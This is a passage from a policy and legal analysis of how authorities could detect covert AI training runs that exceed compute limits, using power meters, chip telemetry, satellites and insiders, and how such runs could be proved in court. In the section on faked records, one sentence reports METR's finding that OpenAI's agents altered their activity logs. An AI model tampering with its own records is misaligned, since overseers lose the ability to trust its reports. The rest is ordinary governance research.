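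The amount of computing capacity that a site of a given size can hide will also grow. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips deliver per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for three years, a 10 MW site would have about four times its current computing capacity and look much the same from above.

Satellite images work less well when a company is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to maintain, but they cannot rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Drones and aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but these also show only the outside of a building. Even if a company declares a data centre, pictures cannot show what its chips are doing.

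### Electricity use

An AI cluster uses a lot of electricity day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that even 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts (kW) with cooling, as much as 20 American households and far too much for an ordinary home. On a business's own meter, the steadiness would stand out more than the amount. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but few use electricity so evenly. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six typically had average use above 90 percent of their monthly peak.

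Utilities already find loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility looked for theft by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This comparison would not detect a company that pays for its electricity, because the company's meter records the power it uses. Investigators would have to examine the data from that meter instead.

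Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about small sites. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as one mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those. Refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Electricity data can therefore produce a list of possible sites, which someone must then visit.

A small cluster that shares a meter with a much larger user may not stand out. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 chips, and asks how many random inspections it would take to catch a run split among such sites. To complete 10^26 FLOP within two years, the offender would need about 130 of them. The chance that n random inspections all miss these 130 sites is roughly (1 − 130/235,000)^n, which falls to 5 percent after about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace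 safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The same approach is much less effective against smaller runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same 95 percent chance of finding one. Under less favourable assumptions about where the clusters are, they would need about 40,000. Both figures hold only if inspectors never overlook a cluster, and the calculation leaves out sites that generate their own power. But nobody knows exactly how much extra computation it takes to train a frontier model across so many sites, so such runs may be harder to carry out than Parshall assumes.

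Parshall chose 95 percent as an illustration and argues that the right target depends on what the offender stands to gain. If a company loses its gain and pays a penalty when caught, it has no reason to cheat once the chance of getting caught exceeds gain ÷ (gain + penalty). For a gain of $5 billion and the $1.2 billion maximum fine from the EU example, that threshold is about 81 percent. If the company can keep its gain, the same fine is too small even if it is certain. Early detection can therefore make a modest fine effective if authorities stop the run before the company benefits.

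### What the chips are doing

Investigators can learn little from the electricity bills of a data centre already known to be full of AI chips. They need to determine whether the chips are running training or inference, which is the work a finished model does when it answers users.

Nvidia's chips have built-in sensors that report power use, memory use and how busy the chip is. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to sort workloads into training, inference and non-AI work with 98.2 percent accuracy. The method needs no new equipment and does not expose the model or its data. But the AI developer's own computers collect the readings, so a dishonest developer could falsify them.

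Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified training with 97 percent accuracy using an external probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip. Installing a probe on every chip in a large data centre would be a huge job, though, and few companies would welcome it.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether one meter on the power supply to a whole facility can detect training. The method relies on the rhythm of training. In each step, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

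The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or a slow component delays the rest, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

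V = (1/N) × [ΣL − λΣ|change in k|]

N is the number of frames, and L measures how far the signal on the path stands out from the typical level in its frame. k is the path's position on the frequency scale, and λ is the penalty for each step it moves along that scale between frames. A real training rhythm scores high because it is strong and its frequency changes slowly, while random peaks score poorly because a path has to jump between frequencies to connect them. If the score V exceeds a set threshold, the method reports that training is taking place.

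On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute period. A standard fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 59 percent when it drifted slightly.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use, because a data centre with no hidden training would set off about three alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day and reduced the target false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run. They also tried eight ways of disguising a run, and most barely affected detection. The strongest disguise they found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected at least 87 percent of such runs within a day.

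Watching for longer would not raise that figure to 100 percent, because almost all the simulated runs that went undetected for a day had signals too weak for the test ever to catch. But in a small experiment, disguising the run increased the computation needed to train a model equally well by 93 percent. With that increase, a company would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time, which would make the run easier to find by other means.

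If meters raised the chance of detection in the worked example from 50 to 87 percent, the penalty needed to outweigh a $5 billion gain would fall from about $33 billion to $19 billion. But real data centres may not match the simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real facility with many chips. The simulated training follows published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real readings. They also used a tiny model to measure how much the disguise hinders training, and companies may find disguises that the researchers did not consider.

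Other regular loads can also look like training. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference, and a chip's own power controls can produce a similar rhythm. Some of these false alarms could recur daily at the same data centre. Investigators could learn to recognise them, but would first need access to the facility.

The meter's most serious limitation is that it cannot distinguish illegal training from lawful training. It works best at a data centre that has declared only inference, where any training is suspicious. A frontier developer trains models all the time, and the rhythm does not show how many FLOP a run has used. An alarm would justify further investigation but might not help convict anyone.

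### Rentals, payments and people

A cloud provider knows which customers rent its chips, how many they use and for how long. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between $120 million and $560 million to rent, so the customer would be hard to overlook. But the provider may not know what the customer is doing, and a customer that splits its rentals among several providers would be less conspicuous to each. Only two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require compute providers to check who their customers are. Rental records also do little to help detect a large developer that uses its own chips.

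Scher suggests that financial investigators could detect chip rentals and the hiring of researchers. Large payments are hard to hide, but it can be difficult to establish who is behind them. For example, C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and describes a network of owners that may have ties to China.

Financial records don't help detect small projects. At the rental prices used earlier, eight H100s for a hundred days would cost $29,000 to $58,000, and a company could easily spend that much on something else.

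Insiders can reveal a run that no instrument would find, because they know its purpose. Their usefulness depends more on how many people are involved than on how many chips are used. In the earlier example, a team of 30 was much more likely than a team of five to include someone who would report the project. Splitting a run among many sites brings in more people. Parshall thinks that 130 small clusters would keep at least one or two technicians busy full-time, and that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

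Investigators can look for a hidden training run before anyone comes forward. Scher suggests interviewing researchers, searching their files under a warrant, and running sting operations in which agents pose as a covert project to find people willing to join it or rent it chips. A loyal employee may lie in an interview, and lie detectors can't be relied on to catch this because scientists have not established that they work for screening. Even so, a company that fears a sting will find it harder to recruit.

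### What is possible today

A government could already use most of these methods against an undeclared site, because satellite images, sales records and bank records exist now. About 85 percent of American commercial electricity meters are smart meters that record use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is enough to find a building with unusually steady demand. Parshall notes that commercial customers have weaker constitutional protection against searches than households do, so American authorities could probably obtain their data more easily.

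The same meters are far too slow to distinguish training from inference, because the method of Kimpson and colleagues needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Someone would have to install suitable meters and protect them from tampering. The random inspections in Parshall's calculation would require thousands of visits a year by people who are trained to recognise AI chips and have the legal power to enter.

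*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly describes whistleblower programmes as ready to use, but says companies could probably get around monitoring devices in or near the chips until researchers make substantial progress on them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that such technology would take one to two years to prepare.

Authorities are currently better at finding a secret data centre than a secret training run inside a known one. This matters most for frontier developers, which could hide a run among the huge number of chips they have already declared. Until meters or inspectors are in place, authorities would have to rely mainly on the developers' employees and records.

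### Experiments too small to find

Research leading up to a large run can be almost impossible to detect. Scher calls eight H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable", because no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. On Parshall's assumptions, they would draw about 13 kW, which would be unusual in a flat but normal in an office or university. Finding the chips would prove little, because the draft agreement behind Scher's proposals would let people own clusters of that size without registering them. Investigators would need to know what experiments people were running on them.

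Such small clusters can produce important ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements to pretraining and estimated the hardware used for each from the original research paper. Scher's figure that about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents comes from this study. One of the 36 was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which its inventors trained on a single machine with eight chips.

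These estimates probably understate how much compute innovation requires. Researchers seldom publish their failed experiments, so Barnett could not count them. Many of the papers also left out later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully.

The amount of hardware used to develop new ideas was also growing, by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Investigators would probably still miss a site of that size in satellite images. But it would use about a megawatt of electricity and cost millions of dollars to rent for a few months, which would give them more to look for.

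## Proving in court that a training run took place

If a law made it a crime to knowingly train a model above a compute limit, a prosecutor who had evidence of a suspicious cluster would still have to prove that a training run took place and exceeded the limit, when it happened, who ran it, and what they knew.

The date of a training run can decide the case, because a criminal law cannot punish a run that finished before the law took effect, and prosecutors must bring most federal charges within five years of the offense. Knowledge may be harder to prove than the date, especially if staff split up the compute figures or left the decisions to AI agents.

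To convict in a criminal trial, jurors must find every element proven beyond reasonable doubt. If they were 95 percent sure of each of the five elements, and the elements were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 77 percent (0.95⁵). In practice, good evidence usually proves several elements at once. A message in which the head of training tells an engineer to keep last night's oversized run out of the logs would be strong evidence of all five.

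### Compute or capability

What the prosecutor has to prove depends on how the law defines the offence. Under a compute limit, the prosecutor has to prove how much compute the training run used. The bill from Sanders and Casar would instead require proof that the system performs at a human level across a broad range of tasks.

The experts in such a case would disagree about which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison. A model might outperform most lawyers and still fail at something a child finds easy. Its scores would also depend on the tools and time it had during the test. The bill covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level, so the experts would have to argue about modifications that nobody had made. They might also be unable to say when the crime happened, because a model may pass human level halfway through training, weeks before anyone tests it.

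A defendant could also argue that the definition is too vague, since the US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. Standard tests would make the definition only a little clearer. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, notes that benchmarks offer little legal certainty because models soon reach the top scores, new tests keep replacing old ones, and no standard approach exists. It supports using compute as an imperfect measure for now, partly because developers already have to track it, but recommends that the law offer a capability test as an option.

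The EU uses both a capability standard and a compute threshold. Its AI Act applies extra duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises with every major release, so a model could meet it in January and fall short by June. The Act avoids much of this difficulty by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. But a company can contest its classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

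This combination is easier to enforce than a pure capability test because the regulator can start with a number. Prosecutors could cite a secret model's high scores as a hint that it came from a large training run, but the company could reply that it used better algorithms or distilled someone else's model.

### Calculating the compute

Investigators can estimate a run's size from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

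Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose invoices show that a company rented 50,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At the peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second used earlier, the chips could have performed at most 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would have taken 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 15 percent utilisation and 1.5 × 10^26 at 35 percent. The company exceeded a limit of 10^26 only if utilisation was above about 23 percent, and the invoices don't record utilisation.

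Official examples would not settle the argument. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a European Commission example in which training a model took 370,000 H100-hours and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 49 percent. At that rate, the 50,000 chips would have performed 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the limit. A defence expert could answer that large clusters waste more time than small ones. The experts might also disagree about the peak speed, because an H100 can perform roughly twice as many operations per second with less precise 8-bit numbers.

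The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) also accept an estimate based on the model's architecture. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and another four when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

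This method works well in court if investigators have seized the model, because they can count its parameters directly. They still need records to show how much text it was trained on. *Training compute thresholds*, a study of the EU rules, warns that compute is harder to estimate for complex architectures and that the field needs standard methods. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the total would greatly overstate the compute. When the hardware and architecture methods give similar answers from separate records, the company will find it much harder to dismiss the result.

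The parties could agree on every calculation and still disagree about which computation counts toward the total. Suppose the seized model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 70 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning added 1.0 × 10^25, for a total of 9.4 × 10^25, which is legal. But the company had also abandoned an earlier attempt after 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP and used 0.6 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data with another model. If both count, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the company has broken the law.

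A similar problem arises when a company improves a model that somebody else trained. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the improvements took 2 × 10^25, the total is above the limit, even though the company did less than a fifth of the computation. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a related EU rule, under which a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, that threshold would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would fall below it.

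American courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A prosecutor would therefore have a poor chance of convicting a company whose training compute was 5 percent over the limit on one reading of the statute and under it on another. The strongest cases would involve runs that exceed the limit however experts count the compute. Careful offenders could exploit this by keeping their runs close to the limit.

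### Why an alarm is not proof

An accurate detection method can still flag many innocent sites when guilty ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centres hide a training run, and investigators use the power meter from Kimpson and colleagues, which has a 96 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate for undisguised runs. One five-minute reading at each site would flag about 9.6 of the 10 guilty sites and 9.9 of the 990 innocent ones, so about half of the flagged sites would be innocent.

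For the best-disguised runs, watched for a full day, the detection and false-alarm rates were 87 percent and 0.1 percent. The meter would then flag 8.7 offenders and about one innocent company, so about 90 percent of flagged companies would be guilty. The table also shows the results if hidden runs are rarer.

| Offenders among 1,000 sites | Detection rate and false-alarm rate | Offenders flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
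|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 percent and 1 percent | 9.6 | 9.9 | 49 percent |
| 10 | 87 percent and 0.1 percent | 8.7 | 1.0 | 90 percent |
| 1 | 96 percent and 1 percent | 0.96 | 10.0 | 9 percent |
| 1 | 87 percent and 0.1 percent | 0.87 | 1.0 | 47 percent |

The usual civil standard, more likely true than not, means a probability above 50 percent. With 10 offenders, the five-minute test falls just short of this standard and the day-long test meets it. The criminal standard has no official number, but judges surveyed have tended to put it at around 90 percent or higher. A court that accepted 90 percent would still convict one innocent company for every nine guilty ones. Nobody knows how many companies are hiding runs, so an expert could not honestly tell the jury which row of the table applies.

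The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 2,000 days at innocent sites and got three false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of 0.05 to 0.44 percent. At the top of that range, the day-long test would flag more than four innocent companies, and the chance that a flagged company was guilty would fall from 90 to 67 percent. Investigators would also need to calibrate the meter with readings taken at the same site when they knew no training was under way.

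Courts are reluctant to rely on statistics alone, even in civil cases. In a 1945 Massachusetts case, a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night. Only one company was licensed to run buses on that street, so the bus probably belonged to it. The court still ruled against the woman, because she had no evidence about the particular bus.

An alarm does not by itself prove that a training run took place, because other regular loads can also set off the meter. If one of those loads runs at a site every day, twenty alarms might be no more convincing than one. Even a correct alarm would not show how large the run was or who ordered it.

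Alarms are more useful for getting a search warrant. American police need probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a "fair probability" of finding evidence. That probability can be lower than 50 percent, so a judge who trusted the meter might approve a search on the strength of one alarm, particularly if investigators had other evidence. Suppose they find that the company cannot account for thousands of chips, and that such a gap is 20 times as common among offenders as among innocent companies. If the gap and the alarm are independent, the odds of guilt rise from 9.6:9.9 (about 49 percent) to 192:9.9 (about 95 percent).

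### Evidence from inside the company

The search will probably produce much better evidence than the alarm that justified it. The table shows what the main types of evidence could prove and how a defence lawyer might attack them.

| Evidence | What it can help prove | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | The run's size and dates, and which account started it | Someone altered the logs or shared the account |
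| Invoices and power bills | How many chips were available, and when | The chips were doing something else |
| Model weights | That a model exists, and how many parameters it has | The company obtained the model from someone else |
| Messages and meeting notes | Who ordered the run and what they knew | The writer was joking, guessing or discussing another project |
| Witnesses | The purpose of the run and any effort to hide it | The witness is lying to get a lighter sentence |

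The hearsay rule limits the use of statements made outside court, but prosecutors can usually introduce ordinary company records under its exception for records that a business keeps routinely. Employees' statements about their work generally count as the company's own, so prosecutors can use them against the company too. A specialist can show that a digital copy is accurate by comparing its hash with the original's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them.

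Seized weights are most useful alongside other records. If investigators also have the data, the code and the saved intermediate versions of the model, an expert could repeat a short stretch of the run and check that it leads from one saved version to the next. If it does, that would be strong evidence that the logs describe how the company made the model. The check would take a tiny fraction of the original run's computing power, but the results might not match exactly because large clusters introduce small numerical differences.

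Witnesses can explain things that are not in any file, such as why a project had a misleading name. Prosecutors in the Volkswagen and Super Micro cases obtained company documents as well as guilty pleas from individuals. A cooperating engineer is likely to face hostile questions about the deal that secured their testimony, so prosecutors would want messages or logs that support the engineer's account.

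### What American judges let a jury hear

Before a jury hears an expert, the judge must decide whether the expert's methods are reliable enough. The Supreme Court set out the modern test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). The judge considers whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists in the field generally accept it. These are guidelines, so a method can fail one and still be admissible. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's role to all expert testimony, including that of engineers.

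Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on enough facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), many courts had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. The 2023 amendment therefore states explicitly that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets them.

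The amendment would matter in a dispute over compute. An expert might multiply correctly in the hardware formula but assume 35 percent utilisation because that is common in the industry. If no evidence ties that figure to the defendant's cluster, the judge should exclude the estimate rather than leave the jury to decide how much to trust it.

The power meter would face more serious objections. Researchers have tested it and measured its error rate, but only on simulated data centres. The work dates from October 2026, so few other specialists have had time to assess it. A judge might reasonably exclude it from a trial until someone has tried it on a real facility. The meter could have even more trouble in a case under SB 53, because California's attorney general would probably sue in a state court, where judges ask whether scientists generally accept a new technique.

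In a criminal case, the defendant also has a right to question the people whose findings the prosecution uses. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited when a substitute expert can tell the jury what an absent laboratory analyst found. The evidence committee reports that lower courts disagree about how far the decision goes, but most seem to bar experts from relying on an absent analyst's report at all. The specialist who extracted the logs may therefore have to testify in person, years later and perhaps after taking a job in the industry.

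### Evidence produced by AI

Investigators who seize millions of log entries will probably use AI to search them. If an expert relies on the AI system's output, Rule 702 applies and the expert must show that the system is reliable. The rules are less clear if an ordinary investigator reports that the system found a run above the limit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example of this gap: no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

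In response, the evidence committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence. An expert must ordinarily explain the system, and the party using it must notify the other side. Under the draft guidance, if nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, judges should in most cases find the answer unreliable unless studies show a low error rate.

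In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the revised draft without hearing from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated then that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. The Justice Department saw no need for Rule 707 because it believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, and told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching criminal courts without experts.

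According to Legal Theory Blog's summary of his article, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, which courts exclude unless an exception applies. The dispute should make little difference to a well-prepared prosecution for covert training, because a prosecutor with a billion-dollar case would call an expert anyway and could ask the expert to check the entries the AI system had found.

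Faked records may be a bigger problem. METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered their activity logs, so a company's records could be false even when no employee has tampered with them. The committee has a working draft of another rule, 901(c), on fabricated evidence. Anyone claiming that AI fabricated a document would need evidence for the claim. The side relying on the document would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

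*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists signs of fabrication that the committee's adviser suggested, including inconsistent timestamps, missing data about a file's origin and gaps in the record of who held it. Prosecutors could look for the same signs in a developer's logs. But the developer could also use the rule against a whistleblower who had only screenshots of company messages. Such disputes still seem rare. In a 2026 survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had seen someone challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

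### Finding a neutral expert

When each side's expert gives a different compute total, a judge without technical training may struggle to choose between them. Rule 706 lets federal judges appoint their own expert, whom both sides can question. In 1996 a judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show that the implants caused diseases of the immune system. The panel gave the courts an assessment that neither side had paid for, but AI can change a great deal in the two years it took.

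In civil cases, a judge can also appoint a special master to supervise part of the dispute. The special master could examine a developer's code and logs in private, settle arguments about access, and report on the total compute used. In a criminal trial, a special master could not replace the jury, which must decide every element of the offence.

A suitable independent expert may be hard to find. The people who best understand how a frontier developer counts compute often work for one, own shares in one or hope to join one. A rival's engineer could have the opposite bias and might learn valuable secrets from the case. Academics tend to have fewer conflicts, but few have managed a run of 10^26 FLOP, and some depend on developers for funding or access to models. Scientists from a government testing institute would have relevant experience, but a defendant might object if the institute had helped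 the prosecution.

Even a small sign of bias can lead a party to object to a court's appointee. In 1997 a judge hearing a dispute between the US government and Microsoft appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master. Microsoft objected, partly because Lessig had joked in an email about selling his soul by installing the company's web browser. An appeals court suspended his work within two months and later ruled that the judge should not have given him such a broad role. A court in an AI case could reduce the risk by choosing a panel with different backgrounds, requiring members to disclose their financial interests, and limiting the panel to specific technical questions.

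### Trade secrets and classified sources

A developer cannot usually withhold evidence just because it is a trade secret. Judges instead restrict who may see it. In software disputes, experts often read source code on a computer without internet access, under an order that forbids them to copy more than a few pages. The same arrangement could work for training logs. Keeping the information secret is harder at a criminal trial, because the public has a right to attend and the judge needs a strong reason to close the courtroom.

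To challenge an alarm, the defendant's experts may also ask for secret information about how the detector works and where investigators set the threshold. Disclosing this could help the next offender hide, so a detector that depended on secrecy would be much riskier to use in court than one that didn't. The power meter should be fairly robust to disclosure, since Kimpson and colleagues tested it against an operator that already knew the method, its threshold and the meter's specification.

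Some leads may come from spies, intercepted messages or secret satellites. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary or an agreed statement of facts, provided the defendant keeps much the same ability to mount a defence. If no substitute meets that standard and the government still won't disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. Prosecutors would often do better to use secret intelligence only to decide where to look, then build the case from invoices and logs. Defence lawyers object to this when it hides how an investigation began, because they cannot challenge a search they don't know about.

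### Deleted records

A company planning a covert run could decide in advance to keep very few records, for example by deleting messages after a day and logs after a week. This is lawful unless a law, contract or expected legal case requires the company to keep the records. When the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005, it noted that companies commonly have policies for destroying documents and that there is nothing wrong with ordinary ones.

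Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one they expect but that has not yet begun, faces up to 20 years in prison. This offence could be easier to prove than the training run, because the prosecutor would have to show that someone deleted the training logs and why, but not how many FLOP the logs recorded.

In a civil case, if a company deleted electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to the company. During a lawsuit brought by the games company Epic, Google let employees decide whether to keep their internal chats, which were deleted after 24 hours by default. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found against Google.

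This remedy is weaker in a criminal trial. Jurors may treat deletion as a sign of guilt, but the prosecutor must still prove every element of the crime, and it would be difficult to show that a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP if the company has erased both the logs and the model. Investigators would have to rely on evidence held elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's bills, an electricity company's meter readings or messages saved on an employee's phone.

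### No right to remain silent for companies

People in the United States can refuse to give evidence that would incriminate them, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1906 that companies cannot. If a grand jury demands a developer's training logs, the company must hand them over even if they prove its guilt. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee. The prosecutor cannot tell the jury which individual produced the records, but can use their contents.

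This is a major advantage in a covert training case, because much of the evidence consists of company records. But a demand for documents works only if the documents exist, and executives can still refuse to testify against themselves. The company can also withhold confidential conversations with its lawyers, unless it was using their advice to commit a crime. Companies have more protection against self-incrimination in some other jurisdictions. Under EU competition law, a company must supply documents and answer factual questions, but the Commission cannot force it to admit that it broke the rules.

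### What a jury managed in the FTX case

The trial of Sam Bankman-Fried shows that a jury can follow a crime hidden in software. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022 after billions of dollars in customer money had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. Much of the case concerned a feature in FTX's code called "allow negative", which let Alameda withdraw more than it had.

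Prosecutors presented the code behind the FTX fraud in a way that jurors could follow without knowing how to program. They displayed the relevant code with records of when FTX's engineers had changed it. Gary Wang, who co-founded the company and helped write the code, explained that Sam Bankman-Fried had told him to give Alameda special privileges. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, described preparing misleading balance sheets for a lender. An accounting professor compared the money owed to customers with what remained in the bank and found a gap of about $9 billion by June 2022. In November 2023, after a trial of about a month, the jury took less than five hours to convict Bankman-Fried on all seven counts.

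A covert training case could follow the same pattern, with logs to show the run, an expert to calculate its size and insiders to explain who ordered it. But prosecutors had advantages in the FTX case that they might lack against a working AI company. FTX was bankrupt, so its new managers had strong reasons to cooperate. Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues had pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. The missing billions also left no doubt that something had gone badly wrong, whereas a jury in a training case might have to decide whether a run used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

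### When a regulator decides the facts

A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by establishing the facts itself. Its staff can include engineers who learn over many cases how developers count compute, while a jury has to learn the subject in a few weeks. American agencies can also consider hearsay and other evidence that a trial judge might exclude. If the company appeals, the court generally asks only whether the agency had "substantial evidence", or enough for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion. An agency could therefore consider readings from a new type of power meter before courts would let a jury hear them, as long as the agency explained the risk of false alarms.

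Judges can still examine technical findings closely. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion, partly for rebates that encouraged computer makers to buy its processors. The Commission had calculated whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched Intel's prices. A court upheld the fine in 2014, but the EU's highest court sent the case back in 2017 because the lower court had not properly considered Intel's criticisms of the calculation. The lower court then found serious errors in the calculation and cancelled the fine in 2022, and that decision became final in 2024. The Commission imposed a smaller fine for the part of its case that survived. A developer with good lawyers could attack a FLOP estimate the same way and delay the final result for years.

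American regulators also face a constitutional limit. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that someone accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks a civil penalty. A developer accused of lying about its compute could argue that the accusation is similar enough to fraud to require a jury too. The argument would be weaker against an order suspending a training licence, because the ruling in *Jarkesy* depended largely on the SEC seeking money as punishment.

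## Proposals to make concealment easier to punish

In the worked example, a covert run brings a developer $5 billion, and the state detects, charges and convicts only 15 percent of offenders, so a fine has to exceed about $33 billion to deter it. Equity fines and daily fines would make a penalty that large easier to impose. Registers, inspectors and rewards for informers would make punishment more likely, so a smaller fine would be enough.

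| What improves | Detection | Charges | Wins in court | Chance of punishment | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent | 15 percent | $33 billion |
| Detection | 80 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent | 24 percent | $21 billion |
| Charges | 50 percent | 80 percent | 60 percent | 24 percent | $21 billion |
| Wins in court | 50 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent | $25 billion |
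| All three | 80 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent | 51 percent | $9.8 billion |

Because the three chances multiply, improving only one has a limited effect. Even with perfect detection, the fine would have to exceed $17 billion. Improving all three works much better, especially if the court also confiscates the $5 billion gain. If each chance rose to a hypothetical 80 percent, a further fine of about $4.8 billion would then be enough, compared with $28 billion at the original chances.

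### Registers and tamper-evident records

Like a training licence, a duty to register large training runs would make violations easier to prove. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict version that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A milder US rule, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

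A register is useful only if the state can check it. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations keep auditable records of their code changes, meetings and compute workloads, and hand over selected records when inspectors ask. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries similarly declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to facility records.

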